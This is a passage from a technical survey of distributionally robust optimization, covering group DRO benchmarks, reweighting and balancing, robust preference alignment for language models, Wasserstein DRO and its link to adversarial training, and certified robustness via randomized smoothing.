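With the usual regularization, group DRO did not help the worst group on CelebA and barely helped it on MultiNLI, though it did help on Waterbirds. The networks were large enough to classify nearly every training example correctly, so the loss was close to zero in every group. The objective is a weighted average of these losses, so it is also close to zero for any model that fits all the training data, even though such models can differ greatly on new data. On CelebA, the ordinary network correctly classified 99.9% of the worst group's training images but only 41.1% of its test images.

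Strong regularization prevents the model from fitting the training data perfectly, so the group weights affect which errors it makes. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images, while group DRO correctly classified 97.5%. Regularization alone lowered the worst group's accuracy on both image datasets, and the large gains came from combining it with group weights.

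Models still generalize less well on small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images in the smallest group, but by 1.0 point in the largest. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. The correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

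A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. After tuning, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Equal sampling fixes the weights in advance, so it can't give more weight to groups that turn out to be harder. Fixed weights that reproduce the group DRO solution always exist for convex losses but may not exist for neural networks, and even in the convex case, finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.

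### Groups that nobody labelled

Labelling the group of every training example can be very expensive. The developer can instead protect every group above a certain size, whoever belongs to it. A group with a share $p$ of the data corresponds to a weight of $1/p$ on its members and 0 on everyone else, and the chi-square divergence of that weighting is

$$p\Big(\frac{1}{p}-1\Big)^2 + (1-p) = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

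A ball of this radius contains every group with a share of at least $p$, so the worst-case loss over the ball is at least as high as each group's average loss. Covering all groups of 20% or more requires a radius of 4, and covering all groups of 5% or more requires a radius of 19.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) uses losses to protect demographic groups that the developer cannot observe. Its aim comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. It also considers how a group's share of the data can shrink over time. If a speech recognizer fails people with a certain accent and they stop using it, the next training set will contain even fewer of them. One drawback is that the method guards against a large ball of distributions around the training data, which also contains groups nobody cares about, such as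 the set of all mislabelled examples.

*Just Train Twice* (2021) instead uses a model's mistakes to infer which examples likely belong to minority groups. The method trains an ordinary model with regularization, then trains another model with more weight on the training examples the first one got wrong. The developer needs group labels only for a validation set much smaller than the training set.

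The early-stopped Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues shows why mistakes are a useful signal. It correctly classified 86.2% of all training images but only 7.1% of the worst group. If that group was the waterbirds on land, the roughly 660 misclassified images included 52 of the 56. Waterbirds on land would then make up about 8% of the mistakes, compared with 1.2% of the full dataset. Most of the upweighted images would still come from other groups, and any mislabeled images would probably be upweighted too. The method also depends on regularization, because a network that fits every training image makes no mistakes.

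*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) divides the training data in two, trains the network's features on one part, and retrains its final layer on the other. The network has not memorized the second part, so its errors there can still reveal a weak group. Nguyen reports better results than both group DRO and Just Train Twice, whether group labels are available for training or only for validation.

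### Does reweighting improve on ordinary training?

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, question whether any of these methods is worth using. They discarded or reweighted examples until the classes or groups had equal influence, and then trained normally. This approach matched the best existing methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) points out that balancing the classes alone, which requires no group labels, can also help.

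Cutting every Waterbirds group to the size of the smallest discards all but 224 of the 4,795 images. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data this way can still help a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Only the most extreme examples determine that boundary. If extreme values are fairly common in the data, a larger group contains more of them and so has more influence on the boundary. Cutting the groups to equal size removes that advantage.

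Reweighting removes no examples, and *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) argues that it therefore changes very little in large models. The simplest case is a linear model $w \cdot x$ with more weights than training examples. Starting from $w = 0$, each training step with example weights $r_i$ is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \sum_i r_i\,(w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

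Every step adds multiples of the training inputs $x_i$, so $w$ remains a combination of them. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every example exactly, so training that reaches zero loss must end at that combination, whatever the positive weights $r_i$ were. The weights affect only the path and speed of training. The paper extends the argument to weights that change during training, as in group DRO, and to very wide neural networks. It also finds that mild regularization doesn't help if the model still fits nearly all its training data.

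This agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found on CelebA under the usual regularization. Their gains came when a strong penalty or early stopping kept the network from fitting every training example, a case the theorem excludes. The theorem also doesn't cover discarding examples, which changes which ones the model has to fit, or retraining on data that the network has not memorized. It is therefore a strong argument against adding weights to an otherwise unchanged training run, but not against group DRO with strong regularization.

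It is harder to settle whether data balancing can match more elaborate methods. Sagawa and colleagues found that equal sampling failed on MultiNLI, but Idrissi and colleagues found balancing competitive across the usual benchmarks. They also found that group labels matter much more for choosing between trained models than during training, which fits the trouble Zhai and colleagues had selecting models without them. A developer with a small labelling budget should probably label the validation data first and try balancing before anything more elaborate.

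### Shifts in prompts and preferences

Developers often fine-tune language models for only a few passes over the data, so the losses stay above zero and reweighting can still have an effect. The following experiments test natural shifts in prompts, preferences and tasks, not deliberate attacks such as prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons in which a person preferred answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ for the same prompt $x$. A reward model $r$ learns to score the preferred answer higher by minimizing

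$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The language model then learns to write answers with high rewards, subject to a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It replaces $r(x,y)$ in the same loss with $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, which compares the probability of the answer under the new model and the original one.

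*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) aims to make methods for learning from human feedback robust to a change in the prompts. It minimizes the worst-case loss over a total variation ball, whose radius is the share of probability that may move from some examples to others. In a batch of ten comparisons with a radius of 0.2, the two with the lowest losses get no weight, and the one with the highest loss gets three times its usual weight. With a radius of 0.9 or more, only the comparison with the highest loss counts.

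One experiment trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons and measured how often the model favoured the better of two answers in other datasets.

| Radius | Reward model on RewardBench | DPO on MT-Bench | DPO on HHH Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 72.3% | 61.1% | 69.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 62.5% | 69.0% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 64.4% | 68.5% |
| 0.8 | 54.1% | 63.5% | 70.6% |
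| 1.0 | 46.4% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

The reward model's best average gain was 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors. Its accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, a gain that Mandal and colleagues say they cannot yet explain. Large radii made reward training unreliable. One run with a radius of 1.0 still scored 71% to 85% on each of the seven reasoning subsets, so the low average probably reflects a collapse in some of the five runs. DPO tolerated larger radii and gained up to 3.3 points on MT-Bench. It also improved from 60.9% to 64.5% on test data from the training distribution, so robustness to shift may not be the only reason for the gains.

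*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. Their ambiguity set covers the joint distribution of prompts, answers and preferences. Their KL version uses the usual exponential weights, proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.005$, which they used for some of their larger models, a comparison whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets 7.4 times its weight. A Wasserstein version penalizes losses that change quickly when the data change slightly.

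In a small test, models were trained on preferences that mostly rewarded expressions of fear, then evaluated on preferences that shifted towards anger. Standard DPO did best near the training mixture but got much worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed stable. Larger models were also tested on general skills. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the KL version with $\tau = 0.01$ scored 0.75 on instruction following and 0.22 on mathematics, compared with 0.62 and 0.03 for standard DPO. On multistep reasoning, however, it scored 0.36, below standard DPO's 0.44. The comparison leaves out the original Llama model, so the robust version may have added skills or only lost fewer of them.

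Xu and colleagues could prove only a slow rate of learning for their robust methods, at which halving the error in the model's parameters takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much for standard DPO. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, proved the faster rate for the same methods, so the gap came from the earlier analysis. Both results assume simplified models and training data with good coverage.

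Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, study training data that mix human-preferred answers with answers written by other models. A classifier estimates how closely each example resembles the human-preferred data. They multiply the example's loss by this score before the KL reweighting, to limit the influence of outliers. They measured how often GPT-4o preferred a Mistral model's replies to the reference answers in a dialogue dataset. With a training method that uses ranked lists of answers, the win rate was 72.8%. Adding KL reweighting alone lowered it to 65.0%, adding the classifier's scores alone raised it to 80.8%, and adding both raised it to 84.0%, so most of the benefit came from the classifier's scores. On summarization, the combination did slightly worse than the original method, at 81.0% against 82.5%.

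### Groups defined by difficulty

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply group DRO to models that learn to solve mathematics problems. Their baseline is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from how the attempts score relative to each other. GRPO normally treats all problems alike, so much of the training goes to problems the model can already solve.

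The method needs no group labels because it groups problems by how often the model has recently solved each one in at least one of eight attempts. Problems move between groups as the model improves. One version, Prompt-GDRO, gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. It uses the average instead of the total so that common, easy problems do not dominate.

The other version, Rollout-GDRO, keeps the total number of attempts fixed but distributes them unevenly. The model learns little from attempts on a problem it always solves, while mixed results give a noisy signal that more attempts can make more precise. The best number of attempts grows with the square root of the signal's variance. If two equally common groups differ ninefold in variance and the budget averages four attempts per problem, the noisier group should get six and the other two. This lowers the combined variance by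 20% compared with an even split.

| Relative gain in pass@8 over GRPO | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-GDRO | 9.74% | 13.13% | 8.96% |
| Rollout-GDRO | 10.64% | 10.59% | 9.20% |

Pass@8 is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of eight attempts. The gains are relative, so an improvement of 13.13% would raise a score of 50% to about 56.6%. Panaganti and colleagues tested the two versions only separately. The scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks, so they show more effective training but not necessarily better protection of the worst group.

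Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, reweight segments within each answer so that a difficult step can count more than the easy text around it. Compared with the same training method without reweighting, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark and by up to 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Training took about 16% longer. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached the same 40.5% on LiveCodeBench, which makes the coding gain less impressive. Jin and colleagues state that their method targets natural shift and treat defences against adversarial prompts as a separate line of work.

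Group DRO can also make a language model worse. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained models to label messages between patients and clinicians with nine kinds of communication, some of them very rare. Standard group DRO lowered the F1 score, which falls with both missed and false labels, by an average of 1.91 points on the three smaller Llama models. Fodeh and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy loss estimates for rare groups and to the requirement that the weights sum to 1, so raising one group's weight lowers the others'.

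STaR-DRO smooths each group's loss over time and raises the weight only of groups that remain difficult, up to a limit. It never lowers an easy group's weight below normal. Averaged over four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, its F1 score on the labels was 1.08 points above ordinary fine-tuning and 2.20 above standard group DRO. The average validation loss across the groups fell by 21.3% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, a much larger change than in F1.

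## Training against small movements of the data points

Reweighting can make night photographs more common in the training data, but it can't make any photograph darker. Wasserstein DRO lets the worst-case distribution change the inputs themselves. It measures the distance between two distributions by the least average cost of moving one onto the other. If moving a data point from $z$ to $z'$ costs $c(z', z)$, the distance is

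$$W_c(Q, P) = \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z',z)\sim\pi}\big[c(z', z)\big],$$

where a plan $\pi$ states how much probability moves from each point of $P$ to each point of $Q$. In classification, changing a label usually has an infinite cost, so only the inputs move.

If there are 100 data points and the radius limits the average distance moved to 0.1, every point may move by 0.1, or one may move by 10 while the others stay still. A plan can also split a point, for instance by moving a tenth of its probability by 100.

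The $p$-Wasserstein distance gives long moves more weight. It raises each distance to the power $p$, averages the results, and takes the $p$-th root. With the same radius of 0.1, if only one point moves, it can move up to 10 units when $p = 1$, 1 unit when $p = 2$ and 0.22 units when $p = 6$. As $p$ grows, this limit approaches 0.1.

### Adversarial training as a special case

In the infinity-Wasserstein distance, the longest move in the plan replaces the average. Each point then has its own cap, and no point can use what another leaves unspent. The worst distribution moves every point to the worst place within its reach:

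$$\max_{W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[L(\theta,x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that the right-hand side is the robust risk that adversarial training is meant to minimize.

An attacker with an average budget is at least as strong as one with a cap of the same size, because any attack that respects the cap also respects the average. Suppose a model classifies four photographs correctly, and their distances to its decision boundary are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. A cap of 0.1 lets the attacker cause errors on two of them, so the error rate is 50%. An average budget of 0.1 gives the attacker a total of 0.4 to divide among the four. Moving the first three to the boundary uses 0.35, and the remaining 0.05 moves a tenth of the fourth photograph's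 probability there, for an error rate of 77.5%. Bai and colleagues note that even papers that motivated their training methods with average budgets tested the models with fixed-cap attacks.

This dependence on distances avoids the problem that Hu and colleagues found with $f$-divergence balls, where the worst-case error rate ranks classifiers the same way the ordinary error rate does. In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) prove that for a small enough radius $\rho$, the worst-case error rate is the ordinary error rate plus $\rho$ divided by the margin. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified training point. With 100 training points and a radius of 0.001, the worst-case error rate is 0.5 percentage points above the ordinary one if the margin is 0.2, and 0.2 percentage points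 above it if the margin is 0.5. Among classifiers that make the fewest training errors, DRO therefore picks the one with the largest margin. At larger radii, it maximizes the average distance to the boundary over the fraction of points closest to it, a form of CVaR.

For linear classifiers, this problem amounts to minimizing a ramp loss plus a penalty on the weights. The ramp loss stops growing once a point is far enough on the wrong side, which limits the influence of a mislabelled example. The loss isn't convex, but standard descent methods appeared to find the best solution in Ho-Nguyen and Wright's simulations. The resulting classifiers tolerated mislabelled points better than ones trained with the usual convex hinge loss.

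### Replacing the budget with a price

Finding the worst distribution seems to require a search over every possible distribution. Duality replaces this with a separate search around each data point. Let $\gamma \ge 0$ be a price per unit of movement. If a plan $\pi$ moves $P$ onto $Q$ at an average cost of at most $\rho$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L(\theta,z')] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(\theta,z') + \gamma(\rho - c(z',z))\big] \le \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(\theta,z)],$$

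$$\text{where} \quad \phi_\gamma(\theta,z) = \max_{z'}\big\{L(\theta,z') - \gamma\,c(z',z)\big\}.$$

The first inequality holds because the unspent budget is never negative on average. The second lets every point move wherever the increase in loss, minus the price of getting there, is greatest. Under mild conditions the best price closes the gap:

$$\max_{W_c(Q,P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[L(\theta,z)] = \min_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(\theta,z)]\big\}.$$

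*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) derives this by splitting the worst distribution into one part for each data point. Only the shared movement budget links the parts, so replacing it with a penalty on movement gives each part a separate problem.

For the four photographs, the best penalty is 2. An error adds 1 to the loss, so $\phi$ is $1 - 2 \times 0.05 = 0.9$ for the first photograph and 0.8, 0.6 and 0 for the others. Their mean is 0.575, and adding $2 \times 0.1$ gives 0.775, the same worst-case error rate as before.

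### Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's algorithm

Solving for the best price at every training step is impractical for a neural network. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, therefore fix the price in advance and minimize the average of $\phi_\gamma$, which they call the robust surrogate. A high price corresponds to a small radius. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

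1. Draw a training example $z$ and start from the unaltered input.
2. Move the input by gradient ascent on $L(\theta,z') - \gamma\,c(z',z)$. The experiments used 15 ascent steps.
3. Compute the loss on the altered example and adjust the weights to lower it.

Step 2 moves an input further when the loss around it rises more steeply. Unlike projected gradient ascent, it never pulls the input back to a fixed boundary.

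The search in step 2 is easy when the loss is smooth and the penalty weight $\gamma$ is high. Suppose the loss near some input has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 2, and the penalty is $\gamma$ times half the squared distance moved. Moving by $\Delta$ then changes the objective by $\Delta + \Delta^2 - \gamma\Delta^2/2$. When $\gamma = 12$, this equals $\Delta - 5\Delta^2$, which has a single peak at $\Delta = 0.1$. When $\gamma = 4$, the peak is at 0.5. When $\gamma$ is 2 or less, the penalty no longer outweighs the curvature, and the expression grows without limit. A real network's loss could have many separate peaks instead. With this form of penalty, any $\gamma$ above the loss's greatest curvature leaves the objective with a single peak, which gradient ascent reaches quickly.

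Networks built from ReLUs, the common units that output zero for negative inputs, have kinks where the curvature is unbounded. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard. They recommend smoother units. With these, training provably approaches a point where small changes to the weights bring no improvement, at the same rate as ordinary training on non-convex problems. Their implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM because of the inner search for perturbations, about the same as other adversarial training.

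### The certificate and the experiments

The dual also gives a certificate. With high probability, for all weights, radii and prices at once,

$$\max_{W_c(Q,P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[L(\theta,z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta,z_i) + \epsilon_n.$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution, and $\epsilon_n$ allows for the error from having only $n$ examples. For a given penalty weight, the certificate is tightest when $\rho$ equals the average transport cost of the movements that the inner search finds. If every example had the slope and curvature above, a penalty weight of 12 would move each input by 0.1, at a transport cost of 0.005. The certified increase in the average loss would be $12 \times 0.005 + 0.05 = 0.11$, plus $\epsilon_n$. Apart from $\epsilon_n$, this is exactly how much the loss rises when every input moves by 0.1.

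For a large network, $\epsilon_n$ can be too big for the certificate to be useful, and Sinha and colleagues leave it out of their plots. They suggest computing the first two terms on test data instead, which bounds the loss under changes to those examples. Both bounds apply to the average loss, so they don't identify which individual predictions an attacker could change.

On handwritten digits, all the networks compared had at least 99% clean accuracy. Against small attacks by projected gradient ascent, their network made fewer errors than networks trained ordinarily or adversarially. The inner problem had a single peak for 98% of the training examples. When they halved the penalty on moving data points to allow larger movements, more than 10% of the examples no longer had a single peak, and the methods' results became harder to tell apart. Against large attacks, their network did worse than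 the alternatives, especially when the attack limited the largest change to any pixel. The guarantee covers only small to moderate shifts because a large radius requires a low penalty, which may not outweigh the curvature of the loss.

In another experiment, a controller learned to balance a pole on a moving cart in a simulation. During training, the robust version worsened the simulated outcomes of its actions, with a larger penalty for larger changes. Sinha and colleagues then changed the simulation's physics and measured how many steps the pole stayed up, to a maximum of 400.

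| Test environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The robust controller's training did not specify these changes, so the result is good evidence of protection against an unspecified shift. However, the task is simple, and the only comparison is with ordinary training.

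### When robustness is a penalty on the weights

For some linear models the worst case has an exact formula, and training needs no inner search. In logistic regression with labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. It changes by at most 1 for each unit change in the score $w \cdot x$, and moving $x$ by a distance $d$ changes the score by at most $\|w\|\,d$. An average movement of $\rho$ therefore raises the average loss by at most $\rho\|w\|$. The worst distributions come arbitrarily close to this limit by moving a tiny share of the probability very far in the harmful direction, where the slope is almost 1. For a 1-Wasserstein ball with fixed labels,

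$$\max_{W_1(Q,P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[L(w,x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_P[L(w,x,y)] + \rho\,\|w\|_*.$$

The dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the most the score can change when the input moves by one unit. For Euclidean distance, it is the length of $w$.

| Weights | Training loss | Length of $w$ | Worst-case loss at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.30 | 5 | 0.80 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 |

The first model has the lower loss under ordinary training, but the second has the lower loss under DRO at any radius above 0.0375. Their weight vectors point in the same direction, so unless the models also have a constant term, they classify every input identically, and the second is only less confident. A lower worst-case loss therefore doesn't always mean fewer errors under attack. The penalty affects the error rate only when it changes the direction of the weights, which it can do when some input features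 are more useful for prediction than others.

Kuhn and colleagues note that this equivalence helps explain why penalties on large weights work well in practice. The equivalence is exact only if inputs can move without limit. Where they can't, as with pixel values between 0 and 1, the penalty is an upper bound on the damage.

### Average budgets and fixed caps in linear regression

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show exactly how the two kinds of budget differ when a linear model with weights $\beta$ minimizes squared error. If $r_i$ is the error on example $i$, the worst-case loss over a $p$-Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$ is

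$$\max_{t_i\ge0} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(|r_i| + t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \le \delta.$$

Each $t_i$ is one example's share of the budget. With $p = \infty$, every example gets a budget of $\delta$, and the method is adversarial training. With $p = 2$, the worst-case loss equals $(\text{root-mean-square error} + \delta\|\beta\|_*)^2$. If the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any coordinate, minimizing this loss gives the square-root Lasso, an established regression method.

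Suppose a model has errors of 0, 0, 0 and 2 on four examples, $\|\beta\|_* = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$. Its ordinary mean squared error is 1. Adversarial training adds 0.5 to every error, which gives a worst-case mean squared error of 1.75. With $p = 2$, the worst case moves the badly fitted example by 1 and leaves the others in place, which gives 2.25. For $p$ below 2 the worst case is infinite, because moving a smaller and smaller share of the probability farther and farther raises the mean squared error without limit.

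Stefansson and colleagues prove that the model's average squared distance from the true relationship, measured at the training points, falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for every $p$ from 2 to infinity. The rate improves to $1/n$ if only a few inputs matter and the inputs are not too strongly correlated. A suitable radius shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(d)/n}$ for $d$ inputs and doesn't depend on the noise level, which is usually unknown. With more inputs than examples, both methods fit the training data exactly, noise included, if the radius is very small. If the radius is very large, both set all the weights to zero. None of these results involves a distribution shift, so they don't show which kind of budget protects better against one.

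### Setting the radius

If the ball around the training data contains the true distribution, the worst-case training loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss. The classical way to ensure this with probability $1 - \beta$ uses a radius of about

$$\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)}$$

for data with $m$ dimensions and large $n$. Halving the radius takes 4 times as much data in two dimensions but 1,024 times as much in ten. Guo points out that this radius ignores the particular dataset, so it can be far larger than necessary. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ also depend on properties of the distribution that the developer may not know, a problem that *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) raises too.

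The bound on the loss can hold even if the ball doesn't contain the true distribution, as long as the error in the losses is controlled. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, review results in which a radius of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ is enough, for example in linear models. Guo learns both the centre and the radius of the ball from data, then calibrates the radius on held-out cases so that the ball contains the true distribution as often as intended if future cases resemble the held-out ones. In tests on stock ordering and investment portfolios, this made the bounds more reliable but didn't consistently give smaller radii or better decisions. The radius with the lowest test loss may not give a reliable bound, so *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) tracks the two separately as the dataset grows.

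For a real shift, Li, Mao and colleagues bound the loss on the shifted distribution directly. They compare the trained model with the best possible model for that distribution. The excess loss is at most the sum of four terms:

- the distance from the shifted distribution to the nearest one in the ball, multiplied by the sensitivity of the most sensitive permitted model;
- a penalty equal to how much the loss of the best model for the original distribution can rise within the ball;
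- the difference between the best achievable losses before and after the shift;
- a sampling error that falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Only the first two depend on the radius. Suppose the shift has size 0.3, the most sensitive permitted model has sensitivity 5, and the best original model has sensitivity 1.

| Radius | Uncovered shift | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
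| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The best radius here equals the size of the shift. If the best original model also had a sensitivity of 5, the sum would be 1.5 at every radius up to 0.3, and DRO would not improve the bound. These sums are upper limits on the excess loss, so a smaller sum suggests a better model but doesn't prove it.

Developers who can't estimate the size of a shift may find it easier to name an acceptable training loss. Robust satisficing, the alternative that Li, Mao and colleagues analyse, minimizes how fast the loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the training data. In the logistic regression example, an acceptable loss of 0.5 selects the weights (0.6, 0.8), while an acceptable loss of 0.4 rules them out and leaves (3, 4). Li, Mao and colleagues find that DRO has the advantage when the developer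 knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Satisficing can do better when the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size.

Birrell and Shen prove finite-sample bounds for a fixed radius that cover more of the methods used in practice. These include the soft cap, which lets an input move freely up to a set distance and penalizes movement beyond it, and a method that combines movement with reweighting. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and there are 10,000 examples. For soft caps and other movement penalties, the lowest worst-case training loss then has at most a 0.03% chance of exceeding its true counterpart by more than 0.02 plus an allowance for the model's complexity. The same limit applies to the chance of falling short by that much. Under suitable assumptions, the allowance shrinks as data accumulate, but for a large network it may be the biggest part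 of the bound.

### Choosing the distance

The choice of distance determines how much of the budget each change uses. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared Euclidean distance of about 148. Adding a coloured polygon that changes every value in 10,000 pixels by 0.5 gives 7,500, about 50 times as much. An average budget that allows the first change to every photograph therefore allows the polygon on only 2% of them. The ambiguity set includes distributions with polygons on that small share of photographs, but a model can have a low worst-case average loss over the set and still fail on nearly every photograph with a polygon.

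A developer who expects such attacks can choose a different cost function. Sinha and colleagues suggest assigning an infinite cost to changes outside a small region, which concentrates the whole budget on that region. They also note that limiting the sum of the pixel changes permits large changes to a few important areas, whereas a large limit on each pixel separately permits changes that can make the entire image unrecognizable. The developer must still know roughly what kind of change to expect.

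The order $p$ affects how conservative the method is. For a small radius $\delta$, Bai and colleagues show that the worst-case loss rises by about $\delta$ times an average of the gradient norms, which measure how quickly the loss changes at each input. This average is the ordinary mean under a fixed cap and the root-mean-square under $p = 2$. If four inputs have gradient norms of 1, 1, 1 and 5, a radius of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.20 under a fixed cap and 0.26 under $p = 2$. Using $p = 2$ therefore penalizes a model more for having a few very sensitive inputs. This is useful if an attacker can choose which inputs to change, but too cautious if every input changes by a similar small amount.

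### Shift combined with corrupted training data

A larger radius is a poor defence against corrupted training data. If one of 100 training points lies 1,000 units from its correct position, the training distribution can be 10 units from the clean one. A ball large enough to contain the clean distribution would then also allow every correct point to move by 10 units.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas avoid this by using the radius only for the shift. The norm penalty already accounts for the worst movement of the data, so their outlier-resistant estimates only have to recover the ordinary training loss. At each step, the algorithm updates the weights using such an estimate in place of a weighted average of the inputs. Their error bound holds even if an adversary inspects the clean data before choosing which examples to replace.

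An earlier approach used a single ambiguity set for both the shift and the outliers. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas show that this approach becomes a variant of CVaR as the set's radius shrinks to zero, so it would still be sensitive to corrupted training data even when there is no shift. Without a shift, their own method reduces to ordinary outlier-resistant learning.

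## Certifying predictions by limiting how fast they can change

The certificate of Sinha and colleagues bounds an average loss, but other certificates apply to a single prediction. For an input $x$, they give a radius $R$ and a proof that the model returns the same class for every $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change $\delta$. The proof covers even the points in this ball that no known attack would find.

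Developers get such a radius by limiting how fast the model's output can change as the input moves. They can average the model's predictions over random noise or build the limit into the network's layers.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often. If the winning class has a vote share of $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, the certified radius is

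$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64$.

The proof is easiest with two classes. When an attacker moves $x$ by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies moves too, but it still overlaps heavily with the old one. Among all classifiers that give class A a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, Cohen and colleagues look for the one that loses the most votes. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart, shows that its boundary is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$. After the move, its vote share for A is

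$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example, a move of 0.5 lowers A's share of the votes from 0.90 to 0.61, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 0.50. Any other classifier with the same starting share keeps at least as many votes for A, so A still wins everywhere inside the radius.

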